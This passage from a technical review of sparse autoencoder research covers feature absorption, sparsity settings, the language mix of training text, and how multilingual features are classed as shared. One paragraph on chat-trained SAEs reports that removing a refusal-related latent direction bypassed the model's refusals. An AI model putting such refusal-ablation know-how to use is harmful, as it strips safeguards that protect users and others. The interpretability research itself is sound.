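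|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 9.00 | 8.06 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

As $b$ grows, the saving approaches 1, the full penalty for firing the general latent. The last row has the same cosine as the latent for "short". If the probe's direction is the one the model uses, then absorbing the letter avoids about 94% of the penalty that a separate letter latent would add on that word. The table also implies that absorption is hardest to spot where it reduces the penalty most, because the absorbing latent then hardly resembles the general direction.

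Chanin and colleagues also prove that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases, so training has no barrier to cross on the way. Write $\mathbf{g}$ for the general direction and $\mathbf{n}$ for the narrow one, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Latent 1 is the general latent and latent 2 the narrow one:

$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \mathbf{g} - \delta\mathbf{n}, \quad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{g}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_2 = \mathbf{n}, \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{n} + \delta\mathbf{g}$$

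When only $\mathbf{g}$ is present, the general latent fires with strength 1 and the narrow one is silent. When both are present, the general latent fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the narrow one with strength 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{g} + (\mathbf{n} + \delta\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{n}$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, while the total activity falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The penalty in the proof depends only on activity, not on the length of $\mathbf{d}_2$, which grows with $\delta$. The loss used for Claude 3 Sonnet includes that length, so the penalty becomes $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This also falls steadily, from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, so the conclusion still holds, though the reduction is smaller.

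Removing the L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem. The toy experiment gave the same pattern with a batch TopK SAE, which instead fixes the average number of active latents. Under that fixed budget, if one latent can represent what would otherwise take two, another latent can be active, which improves the reconstruction.

Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the strength of feature 0 vary slightly, a single combined latent could no longer match the proportions of the two features every time, so the general latent fired weakly as a correction. With both features at full strength, the general latent fired at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when feature 0 occurred alone. When feature 0 dropped to 0.75, the general latent did not fire. So in a real dictionary, whether a partly absorbed latent counts as active in some language may depend on the threshold the researcher sets.

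### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they calculate for each letter as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. They start with the single latent that best predicts it and keep adding latents as long as each one raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary splits, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
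2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those tokens. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.
4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

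They applied this to the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. It showed no clear trend across layers but varied a lot between letters. They also found absorption in smaller sets of SAEs that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The rate is probably an underestimate. The metric misses absorption that is split between two narrow latents. It also misses partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive. It stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the position where it will give its answer, and ablating anything at the original word has little effect. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they report that a fairly wide range of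 values gives similar results. Absorption is well established, but the rates are specific to first letters in English.

### A plural latent that goes silent in Turkish

In the invented model, $\mathbf{p}$ is the direction for plural and $\mathbf{t}$ is the direction for Turkish. A dictionary for this model might have both a general plural latent along $\mathbf{p}$ and a Turkish plural latent along $\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{p}$. At the word *kitaplar* ("books"), the Turkish plural latent reconstructs the activation on its own, and the sparsity penalty pushes the general plural latent's activation towards zero. The general latent still fires on English and Chinese plurals, so its activations would suggest a plural feature that excludes Turkish, although the model uses the same direction in all three languages.

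Ordinary checks could easily miss this. If 5% of the plural nouns in a test set are Turkish, a latent that fires on every plural except the Turkish ones still has a recall of 95%. Researchers usually name a latent after reading the examples on which it fires most strongly, and those would all be plural nouns.

A search for related latents can fail as well. A common way to test whether a narrow latent is a special case of a general one is to check whether the general latent fires whenever the narrow one does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this activation coverage and show that it can pair unrelated latents, such as one for times of day and one for political parties. It can also miss real relationships. Under full absorption, the general plural latent never fires together with the Turkish one, so the coverage is zero and the search would find no relationship.

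The comparison with "short" is imperfect, however, because "short" is a single word and Turkish is a whole language. A closer counterpart would be a latent for *kitaplar* itself, which would stop the plural latent from firing on that word but on no other Turkish plural. For the plural latent to stay inactive on all Turkish plurals, a dictionary needs either a great many word latents or one latent for Turkish plurals in general. Word latents are presumably most numerous in the language that dominates the dictionary's training text, so absorption by single words might suppress the plural latent more in English than in Turkish, though no experiment has measured this.

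### Absorption or composition?

Absorption requires that the narrow feature never occurs without the general one. Feature composition looks similar but has no such requirement. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as one latent standing for a conjunction such as "red triangle" when colour and shape are separate factors that often occur together. Being red does not imply being a triangle, or vice versa.

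Till (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"?*, explained early on why an L1 penalty would produce such latents. If two features often occur together, a third latent for the combination reduces total activation whenever they do. Till argued that the split latents Bricken and colleagues had found for the word "the" in mathematical and in physics text were such combinations. A latent for "plural in Turkish" has the same structure, with a language in place of the subject area.

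Absorption needs no additional latent, because the narrow feature's existing latent also takes on the general direction. Composition does need one, and Till points out that this could leave a rare feature without a latent. Suppose that the features have length 1 and that the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.2. After accounting for the L1 penalty slightly weakening activations, a latent for a combination of two features lowers the loss by about 0.11 each time the combination occurs. Giving the same latent to a feature that has none would lower the loss by 0.81 each time that feature occurs. The combination therefore gets the latent only if it is about eight times as common as the missing feature, or if the dictionary has latents to spare.

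*Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models* (2024) tested SAEs on data structured almost like pairings of a language and a concept. Each activation combined one of two features from a first set with one of two from a second, with all four combinations equally likely. The SAEs strongly tended to learn the combinations instead of the original features. When the strengths of the paired features always matched, only one of five SAEs learned any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly.

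A reader of that post objected that the original features had no special status in the first version, because every activation was a pair and nothing in the data suggested that the separate features, rather than the pairs, were the true units. The post's author agreed. The objection partly applies to languages. Turkish occurs without plural at every singular noun, but plural never occurs without some language. The SAE's training data include $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{p}$ for Turkish, and $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{e}+\mathbf{p}$ for English, but never $\mathbf{p}$ alone. The evidence that $\mathbf{p}$ is a unit is that the same difference appears in every language. The sparsity penalty does not reward this regularity, which matters only when latents are scarce.

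Whether per-language variants come from absorption or composition depends on what the model adds for a concept in a particular language. If the activation at a Turkish plural is just $\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{p}$, the sum of a Turkish direction and a plural direction, then language and number vary independently, and a Turkish plural latent is a composition. If the activation also includes a remainder $\mathbf{r}$ specific to Turkish plurals, a latent for $\mathbf{r}$ can absorb $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{p}$, because $\mathbf{r}$ never occurs without them. If the three directions are orthogonal and have length 1, one latent along their sum has an L1 penalty of 1.73, compared with 3 for three separate latents.

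For grammar and ordinary vocabulary, composition seems the better description by default, since most concepts can occur in any language and most languages can express any concept. Absorption is more plausible for features tied to one language, such as its particular endings, spellings and idioms. The boundary isn't sharp, because mild absorption can occur even when the narrow feature doesn't strictly imply the general one. In another toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the narrow feature occur without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both were present.

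Firing patterns cannot distinguish a composed latent from an absorbing one, because the general latent does not fire on Turkish plurals in either case. The decoder direction of the Turkish plural latent is more useful. A composed latent contains only the Turkish and plural directions, whereas an absorbing latent has a component left over after a researcher removes them. That component might also be noise from training, so the researcher would still have to show that it affects the model's output.

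### How L0 changes precision and recall

The sparsity setting affects how reliable every latent is, even those unaffected by absorption. A latent's precision is the proportion of tokens it fires on that have the property, and its recall is the proportion of tokens with the property that it fires on. Chanin and colleagues measured both for the best first-letter latent in each Gemma Scope dictionary and found that none matched the linear probe. Latents from dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those from dictionaries with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

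With a low L0, a plural latent would seldom fire on anything other than a plural, but it would miss many plurals. This biases a study towards finding language-specific latents. For example, a latent might fire on 90% of English plurals and 40% of Turkish ones, and a rule that requires it to fire on at least half of the plurals in every language would classify it as not shared.

Low recall reduces overlap even if it is the same in every language. Suppose a latent fires on a proportion $r$ of plurals in both English and Turkish, and misses them at random. Across translated pairs of plural nouns, it fires on both words $r^2$ of the time and on at least one of them $2r-r^2$ of the time. The ratio, which is the Jaccard index for this one latent, is

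$$\frac{r^2}{2r - r^2} = \frac{r}{2-r}$$

With a recall of 0.9 the overlap is 0.82, and with a recall of 0.5 it is 0.33, though the latent treats language the same way in both cases. The calculation would give the same result for two English paraphrases. This fits the uniform fall in overlap that *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* found in its larger dictionaries and attributed to sparser activation.

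A high L0 produces the opposite bias. The plural latent would fire on most plurals in all three languages, and so appear shared, but it would also fire on singular nouns, numerals or lists. The shared concept might then be as vague as "noun". An extreme case is a latent that fires on half of all tokens at random. Its overlap on translated pairs is 0.33, the same as that of a perfectly precise plural latent with a recall of 0.5. Measuring overlap on unrelated sentences distinguishes the two, because the random latent overlaps just as much on those as on translations.

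One value of L0 may not avoid both errors for every concept. For single first-letter latents, the average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2b and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 differed between letters. For rare letters such as Z it was the lowest they tried, while for others it was around 30 to 50. If rare and common concepts generally do best at different L0s, the same could be true of rare and common languages, and a single setting would then favour some languages over others.

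### What happens when L0 is too low

A low L0 can leave latents with high precision but low recall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that it does more damage by changing the decoder directions. In one experiment, they used five features, of which two were present on average, and made feature 0 tend to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away, and the latents for the other four features all took on some of feature 0. When they made feature 0 tend not to occur with the others, the same latents took on a negative amount of it.

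The reason is again reconstruction error. In a larger version of the experiment, with 50 features and an average of 11 present at once, the researchers set the L0 of a dictionary of the true features to 5, and its mean squared error was 4.88. An SAE trained at the same L0 mixed the features in its latents but had an error of only 2.73. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity, as is usual, would reject the correct dictionary. Too high an L0 (18 in this experiment) also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent.

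Their proof includes a numerical example that fits languages well if the first feature is Turkish and the second is plural. Turkish occurs alone in 40% of the activations and together with plural in another 40%, and plural never occurs alone. The SAE can fire only one latent at a time. If its Turkish latent points purely along Turkish, it reconstructs the singular nouns exactly but misses the plural part of the others, for an average error of 0.4. If the latent instead mixes Turkish and plural in the ratio 6 to 4, the error falls to about 0.15. The dictionary also has a pure plural latent, but it does not fire on Turkish plurals because the mixed latent matches them better. A tight limit on active latents can therefore hide a shared plural direction without any implication between features or an additional latent for Turkish plurals.

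Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the result to any number of features. Whenever some activations contain more features than the budget allows, a small change that mixes features lowers the correct dictionary's error. This could affect languages unequally. The Turkish word *evlerimizde* ("in our houses") expresses plural, possession and location in a single word, where English uses three. If the model represents all of this at one token, a fixed budget would run out sooner in Turkish.

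Mixing can also distort the latent meant to be shared, as hedging might with the baseball latent. If a plural latent picks up 0.3 of the English direction and −0.3 of the Turkish one, and its encoder points the same way, it responds with 1.3 to an English plural and 0.7 to a Turkish one, even though the plural part of the activation is identical. With a threshold of 1, the latent would fire only in English.

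Nobody knows how many features a real model has active at once, so it is hard to say how many published dictionaries have this problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right L0 from the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. In their toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0, because latents that mix in the same features become more alike. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they estimated an L0 of about 200 to 250. Small groups of latents also did best at predicting known properties of text at roughly that L0, across more than 100 tasks. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

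These values are several times higher than the best ones for first letters. The difference may come partly from the tests, since the first-letter figures are for one latent and one kind of property, while these combine up to 16 latents over many tasks. It may also be that no single value is right for every latent. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents in the same dictionary were firing too much and others too little. They describe their measure as better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. They trained these dictionaries on the Pile, so even a well-supported value would mainly apply to English.

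The right L0 also depends on dictionary size. In the toy model with 50 features, a dictionary with 25 latents came closest to the true features at an L0 of 7.6 instead of 11, because it had fewer features to represent. If a study varies dictionary size but holds L0 fixed, it also changes how far each dictionary is from its best L0. If larger dictionaries appear to share less between languages, part of the reason could be that the fixed L0 is too low for them. Loosening the firing threshold after training may restore some recall, but it can't correct decoder directions that are already mixed.

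### HiPACE and one language at a time

These results all concern a given level of sparsity. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, instead ask at what penalty a dictionary should drop its narrow latents and keep only a general one. They also call this "absorption", but it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe. The general latent takes over from the narrow ones, which this report calls merging. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in an appendix, saying that their theory does not predict the kind of absorption seen with "short".

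Their model has a parent direction $\mathbf{v}$, such as "fruit", and children such as "apple" and "banana" with directions $\mathbf{v} + \alpha\mathbf{r}_i$. Each $\mathbf{r}_i$ is peculiar to one child and perpendicular to everything else, and $\alpha$ sets its size. When $k$ children are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, and the penalty charges $\lambda$ for every active latent. A dictionary of children reconstructs the activation exactly with $k$ latents and costs $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent uses one latent but loses the individual parts, so it costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

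$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The boundary is $2\alpha^2$ with two children present and $1.5\alpha^2$ with three, and it approaches $\alpha^2$ as $k$ grows. A single general latent therefore becomes worthwhile at a lower penalty when more children occur together.

Zhang and colleagues report that the formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 of their synthetic settings. This check mostly confirms the algebra, because it compared the same two strategies on sampled data. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they came within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the researchers' preregistered measure failed, with a correlation of +0.41 where they had required −0.6 or lower. They traced this to the effect of family size and developed a different measure, which had the predicted sign on held-out word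 families (−0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11). The word families came from WordNet, an English lexical database.

In the multilingual case, the parent is plural and the children are English, Turkish and Chinese plurals. A noun normally belongs to one language, so $k$ is 1. The formula then divides by zero, and its derivation covers only $k \geq 2$, but the losses can be compared directly. The per-language dictionary has a loss of $\lambda$. The shared one has a loss of $\lambda + \alpha^2$, because it also uses one latent but fails to reconstruct the part specific to the language. Both losses include the same penalty, so no value of $\lambda$ gives the shared dictionary the lower loss. A dictionary that keeps the parent and adds a separate latent for each $\mathbf{r}_i$ reconstructs exactly but has a loss of $2\lambda$, which is also higher than that of the per-language dictionary.

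Under these assumptions, a stronger sparsity penalty never favours a single shared latent over per-language ones. However, the comparison doesn't penalise having three latents instead of one. A shared latent can still be better when latents are scarce, or when $\alpha$ is so small that the per-language part is hardly worth reconstructing. If two language variants were active at the same token, as might happen in a translation prompt, $k$ would be 2 and a penalty above $2\alpha^2$ would favour the shared latent.

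## How the language mix of the training text shapes the dictionary

Training minimises the average loss over the dictionary's own training text, so a latent's value depends on how often it fires in that text and how much it reduces the loss each time. Changing the language mix (the share of each language in that text) can therefore change which concepts get a latent in which languages, even when the model stays the same.

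Suppose a concept comes up once per 10,000 tokens in every language, and a dictionary is trained on 250 million tokens, 95% of them English and 0.25% in each of 20 other languages, including Turkish. The text has 23,750 English examples of the concept but only about 62 Turkish ones. An even split across the 21 languages would give each about 1,190. Ten times as much text in the original proportions would raise the Turkish count to 625, but there would still be 380 English examples for every Turkish one.

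Under the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary trained on the mostly English text would need about 4 million live latents to have a 50% chance of containing a separate latent for the Turkish version of the concept. A dictionary trained on the even mix would need about 210,000.

### When a language has too few examples

What happens to the Turkish version without its own latent depends on how close it is to the English one. Let the model's two directions have length 1 and a cosine of $c$, and suppose the dictionary has a latent along the English direction $\mathbf{d}$. If that latent fires with strength $f$ on a Turkish example $\mathbf{x}$, the loss is

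$$\|\mathbf{x} - f\mathbf{d}\|_2^2 + \lambda f = 1 - 2cf + f^2 + \lambda f$$

This is lowest at $f = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent fires at 0.8 on English examples. If $c$ is 0.8, it fires at 0.6 on Turkish ones, and a researcher would probably call it shared. If $c$ is 0.2, it doesn't fire on Turkish at all. The Turkish direction is then left entirely in the reconstruction error, and the researcher sees an English-specific latent with no Turkish counterpart. In both cases, training the dictionary on an even mix would not change the model's two directions.

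Correcting this would reduce the training loss only slightly. With $c = 0.8$, a separate Turkish latent would lower the loss by 0.28 per example, or about 17 over the 62 examples. Using that latent instead for a nuance of the English concept would lower the total loss more, even if the reduction were only 0.001 at each of the 23,750 English examples. In the even mix, the Turkish latent would lower the total loss by about 333, and the English nuance would have to lower it by 0.28 per example to match that.

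Some grammatical structures have no close English equivalent. The Turkish suffix *-miş* can mark that the speaker did not witness an event, so *gelmiş* can mean "has apparently come". An English-only dictionary might cover it with a latent for words like "reportedly", or leave it in the reconstruction error. The mostly English dictionary of Brinkmann and colleagues had lower reconstruction scores for Turkish and Chinese, which is consistent with such losses, though an average score does not show which structures are missing.

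One common training step could help offset the scarcity of text in some languages. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset latents that had stopped firing so that they matched activations the dictionary reconstructed badly. Text in rare languages should be overrepresented among those activations, so resetting could give it some latents, though the new latents would still have to compete with English ones afterwards.

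The language mix also changes the dictionary's effective size for each language. An English-only dictionary can use all its latents for English, while a 21-language dictionary of the same width must also cover 20 other languages, so English concepts should split more in the English-only one. Comparing dictionaries of the same width that differ only in their language mix therefore does not hold constant the number of latents available per language.

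A language's share of the training text depends on the unit a researcher counts. In *Reading The Dictionary*, Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues list their training data by rows of text and warn that a Japanese line contains many more tokens than an English one, which gives Japanese more weight than its 2.46% of the rows suggests. Counting tokens solves that problem, but if Turkish needs twice as many tokens as English to express the same content, an even split by tokens still contains only half as many Turkish examples of each concept as English ones.

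### The evidence from chat data

The clearest demonstration that the training text matters comes from an experiment that did not compare languages. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one with text from the general-purpose Pile and the other with chatbot conversations from LmSys-Chat-1M. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings.

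They tested both on the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions. This is a good test because the direction is defined without using any dictionary. It took more than 32 Pile latents to reconstruct the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The Pile latent closest to it often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and seemed to represent references to harm in general. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the SAE to learn a latent for them, while harmful subjects are more common. If so, the latent for a common concept stood in for a rarer, related one, as the English latent does for Turkish in the example above.

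Removing the chat SAE's latent direction from the model bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself, so the latent affected the model's behavior as well as matching some of the text. The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the training text mattered more than which of the two models supplied the activations.

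Each SAE also became less sparse and less accurate on the other's data:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |

If a dictionary trained on English behaves the same way on Turkish text, it will have more active latents and a worse reconstruction than on English text. The extra active latents could increase the overlap between unrelated sentences in the two languages, so a researcher should measure L0 separately for each language.

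Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and data, so some differences between their dictionaries could be due to chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. A gap of more than 32 latents to one seems large for a chance difference, but smaller differences between an English and a multilingual dictionary need to be checked by comparing several runs on the same text.

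Work on specialised data also suggests that the training text affects which latents a dictionary learns. Kissane and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic experiment in which adding text about biological weapons to the training mix produced more latents on that subject. *Domain specific SAEs* (Drori, 2024) compared several ways of adapting dictionaries to a subject area. One method found features that were rarer in web text and less similar to those of a general SAE, but other methods better preserved the model's performance in that area. A researcher adapting an English dictionary to Turkish might also have to choose between finding new latents and preserving performance.

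Later work changed how the training text is fed to the SAE. *Training superior sparse autoencoders for instruct models* criticises the usual training for jumping between unrelated texts. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its method has a mean squared error of 0.65, compared with 5.20 and 1.51 for two standard methods. In multilingual training, the arrangement of the languages may therefore matter as well as their proportions. If a Turkish passage follows an English one in the same input, the model's activations on the Turkish words may contain information from the English.

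### English-only and multilingual dictionaries compared

*Multilingual Steering by Design* compares JumpReLU SAEs trained on English-only and multilingual Wikipedia text for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs have the same architecture and training settings. The multilingual text is split equally among 21 languages, including English, Turkish, Chinese, Maltese and Tibetan.

The paper describes a corpus of 2.1 billion tokens for each set of SAEs, but reports that each SAE trained for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens. The larger figure may be the pool from which training drew, though the paper does not explain the difference. A concept that appears once per 10,000 tokens would have 10,000 examples per language in the full corpus, but only about 585 per language in 123 million tokens. The comparison between English-only and multilingual training is fair either way,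 since both used the same amount of text.

The experiment tests steering, which changes the model's output by adding a vector to its activations. The paper averages the latent activations over text in the target language, subtracts the average over all the other languages, and adds the difference while the model runs. In the translation test, the prompt is a request in one language, such as German, to translate an English sentence, and steering is meant to produce the output in another, such as Arabic. The table gives the percentage of outputs in the intended language and the COMET score, an automatic measure of translation quality.

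| Model and layer | Intended language, multilingual SAE | Intended language, English-only SAE | COMET, multilingual SAE | COMET, English-only SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 14 | 54.4% | 52.2% | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemma, 23 | 24.3% | 21.7% | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Llama, 13 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 66.3 | 60.4 |
| Llama, 15 | 57.0% | 60.9% | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama, 19 | 24.1% | 21.3% | 68.7 | 62.8 |

Multilingual training improved translation quality in every row, but only slightly at Gemma's best layer. In Llama, the English-only SAEs did better at producing the intended language at layers 6 (68.8% to 54.2%), 13 and 15, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that multilingual SAEs consistently do better at this in both models. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether a gap of two to four points comes from the training text or the random starting weights.

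Whatever the size of the effect, this kind of steering can't reveal whether concepts split by language. Write $D$ for the matrix of decoder directions, and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}^{+}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}^{-}$ for the average latent activations in the target language and in the others. The procedure also adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, so the steered activation is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha D(\bar{\mathbf{z}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{z}}^{-})$$

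where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because decoding is linear, $D(\bar{\mathbf{z}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{z}}^{-})$ is just the average reconstruction in the target language minus the average reconstruction in the others. The invented model of plurals had one exact dictionary with a shared plural latent and another with three per-language ones. Both would give exactly the same steering vector.

The benefit of multilingual training must therefore come from better reconstruction of the average differences between languages. This is modest evidence that English-only dictionaries leave some language-specific structure in the reconstruction error. It is not evidence either way about whether multilingual training produces more shared latents.

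The paper also scores each layer for "multilinguality" and "separability". It computes a contrast vector for each language, again by subtracting the average of the other languages from that language's average, and correlates the vectors. Multilinguality is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues, which is the proportion of the variation that lies along a single axis. Separability is 1 minus multilinguality. The paper recommends steering at layers where the two scores are about equal, which are layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and between layers 13 and 15 in Llama.

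Since the scores always add up to 1, they can't both rise, so they can't support the claim that multilingual training strengthens shared and language-specific structure together. The name "multilinguality" is also misleading, because a high score means that the languages differ mainly along one axis, with some toward each end. With two languages, the contrast vectors are exact opposites, and the score is 1 however little the languages have in common. With more languages, some weighted sum of the contrast vectors is still zero, so they can't all point the same way.

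This affects how to interpret the results for LLaMA-Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Its separability was lower than that of the model's own activations at every layer. The differences between languages had collapsed towards a single axis, as they might if the dictionary separated English from other languages but hardly distinguished Turkish from Chinese. Steering with it almost never worked, producing the intended language at most 2.4% of the time in translation.

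The paper attributes the failure to LLaMA-Scope's design and its English-heavy training text. The training text can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's own English-only SAEs reached 68.8% on the same model. The steering strength might also matter, since the paper used $\alpha = 5$ for every Llama SAE and a strength that suits one set may be wrong for another.

### The model's mix and the dictionary's mix

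Researchers who use public SAEs depend on someone else's choice of training text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI trained on RedPajama-v2, which is mainly English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The study covers many more languages. If it finds fewer latents for a language outside those five, the cause could be the model or the lack of training text in that language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026) also relies on public SAEs.

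The language mix of a dictionary's training text can differ from that of the model's, even when researchers choose the dictionary's text themselves. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues studied a model whose training text was about 56% English and 35% Japanese. They trained an SAE on equal amounts of English and Japanese Wikipedia, 165 million tokens in all. Using SAEs trained this way, they found that models first learn the two languages separately and later align them, particularly in the middle layers, and that this alignment is stronger in larger models.

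Equal amounts of English and Japanese text are a sensible choice for comparing the two languages, but the dictionary would be unsuitable for the model's other languages. The model was also trained on 0.3 billion tokens of Chinese, while the SAE's training text had no Chinese portion. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so Japanese latents might well fire on Chinese text and appear to be shared by Japanese and Chinese. The SAE was trained on only the first 64 tokens of each article, which in an encyclopedia usually define the article's subject, so its latents may be better suited to definitions than to other text.

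*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* varies the language mix of the model's training text but keeps the dictionary's fixed. Its main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and are trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English makes up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text, with the rest divided equally among the other four languages. The transcoders, which are used in place of SAEs, are trained on equal amounts of all five languages for every model, so the dictionary's language mix can't explain any differences in results between models.

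The study's main result hardly changed with the language mix. The study scores each unit by how evenly its activity spreads across the five languages. In every mix, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output, even at 90% English, where each of the other languages made up only 2.5% of the text, or roughly 89 million tokens. A model trained on the four other languages without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. The sharing in the middle layers therefore doesn't seem to depend on having one dominant language.

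The dictionary may still have affected how much sharing the study found. The transcoders have 24,576 units per layer. If the frequency rule applies to them, a concept that comes up once per 10,000 tokens in each of the five languages is common enough to get a shared unit. Each language's version of it comes up only once per 50,000 tokens of the whole mix, which is too rare to get a separate unit. But transcoders of the same size had mostly language-specific features in the early and late layers, so size alone can't explain the rise in sharing in the middle layers. The shape of the curve is therefore better evidence about the models than its height. Even the shape may depend on the model's depth, because the study did not find it in models with only four layers.

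The study also reports that the overlap between English-specific features and those of other languages grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the model's training text rose. It interprets this as a sign that the languages converge on English. But it counts a feature as specific to a language when at least half of the sequences that activate the feature are in that language. Under that rule, a feature can be specific to two languages only if each supplies exactly half of those sequences. The stated rule can't produce overlaps this high, so they are poor evidence of convergence.

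No transcoder in this study was trained on mostly English text, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* did not vary the language mix of the model's training text. Training English-heavy and balanced dictionaries on both English-heavy and balanced models would show whether an English-heavy dictionary gives as distorted a picture of a balanced model as of an English-heavy one. It would also help to interpret results from commercial models, where outsiders usually don't know the precise language mix of the model's or the dictionary's training text.

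### Monolingual models and shuffled weights

Another way to remove the mix is to use monolingual models. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose doing this with Goldfish, a collection of small models for 350 languages. They would train a separate SAE on each model, run the FLORES-200 sentences through every model in its own language, and match latents that respond to the same sentences. Because each dictionary would be trained on only one language, it could not make a latent look shared by merging two languages.

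The paper presents a plan and predictions, without results. Two of its three baselines would not work as baselines. One shuffles the order of the latents before matching, but order does not affect the best match, so the score would always equal the real one. Another matches a dictionary with a reordered copy of itself, which gives a perfect score and therefore an upper limit. The third shuffles the sentences, which is a proper test because it would show how much correlation appears by chance when a search can choose among thousands of latents.

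*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) also uses the Goldfish models to study whether language-independent structure can develop without joint training, and adds larger monolingual models such as Zh-Pythia for Chinese. If separately trained models develop matching features, the languages or the subjects people write about must have enough in common to produce them. Even then, a multilingual model might not represent English and Turkish plurals by one direction, because it could learn a separate but similar structure for each language.

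Zhou and Salhan expect to find universal latents for punctuation, numerals and similar marks. Because these marks are similar across languages, their latents could appear in every language even if the model had not learned much. Bricken and colleagues devised a control to separate what a model has learned from what is already in the text. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained one-layer model, which destroys what it has learned but keeps the same weight values, and trained a new dictionary on the resulting activations. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would have.

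The same control would be useful for a multilingual model. After shuffling, a latent for the token "2024" could still fire in English, Turkish and Chinese, because all three use the same token. A latent for plurals should not fire in all three, because the languages mark plurals with different tokens or not at all. If latents that fire on plurals in all three languages appeared only with the trained weights, the sharing would probably come from the model's training. But the control would not rule out that the dictionary was too small and merged separate features.

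## How features are counted as shared or language-specific

Few latents fire in exactly one language or equally often in all of them, so researchers need a rule for classifying latents as shared or language-specific from their activations. The published rules measure different things, and two researchers can therefore get different counts from the same dictionary and text.

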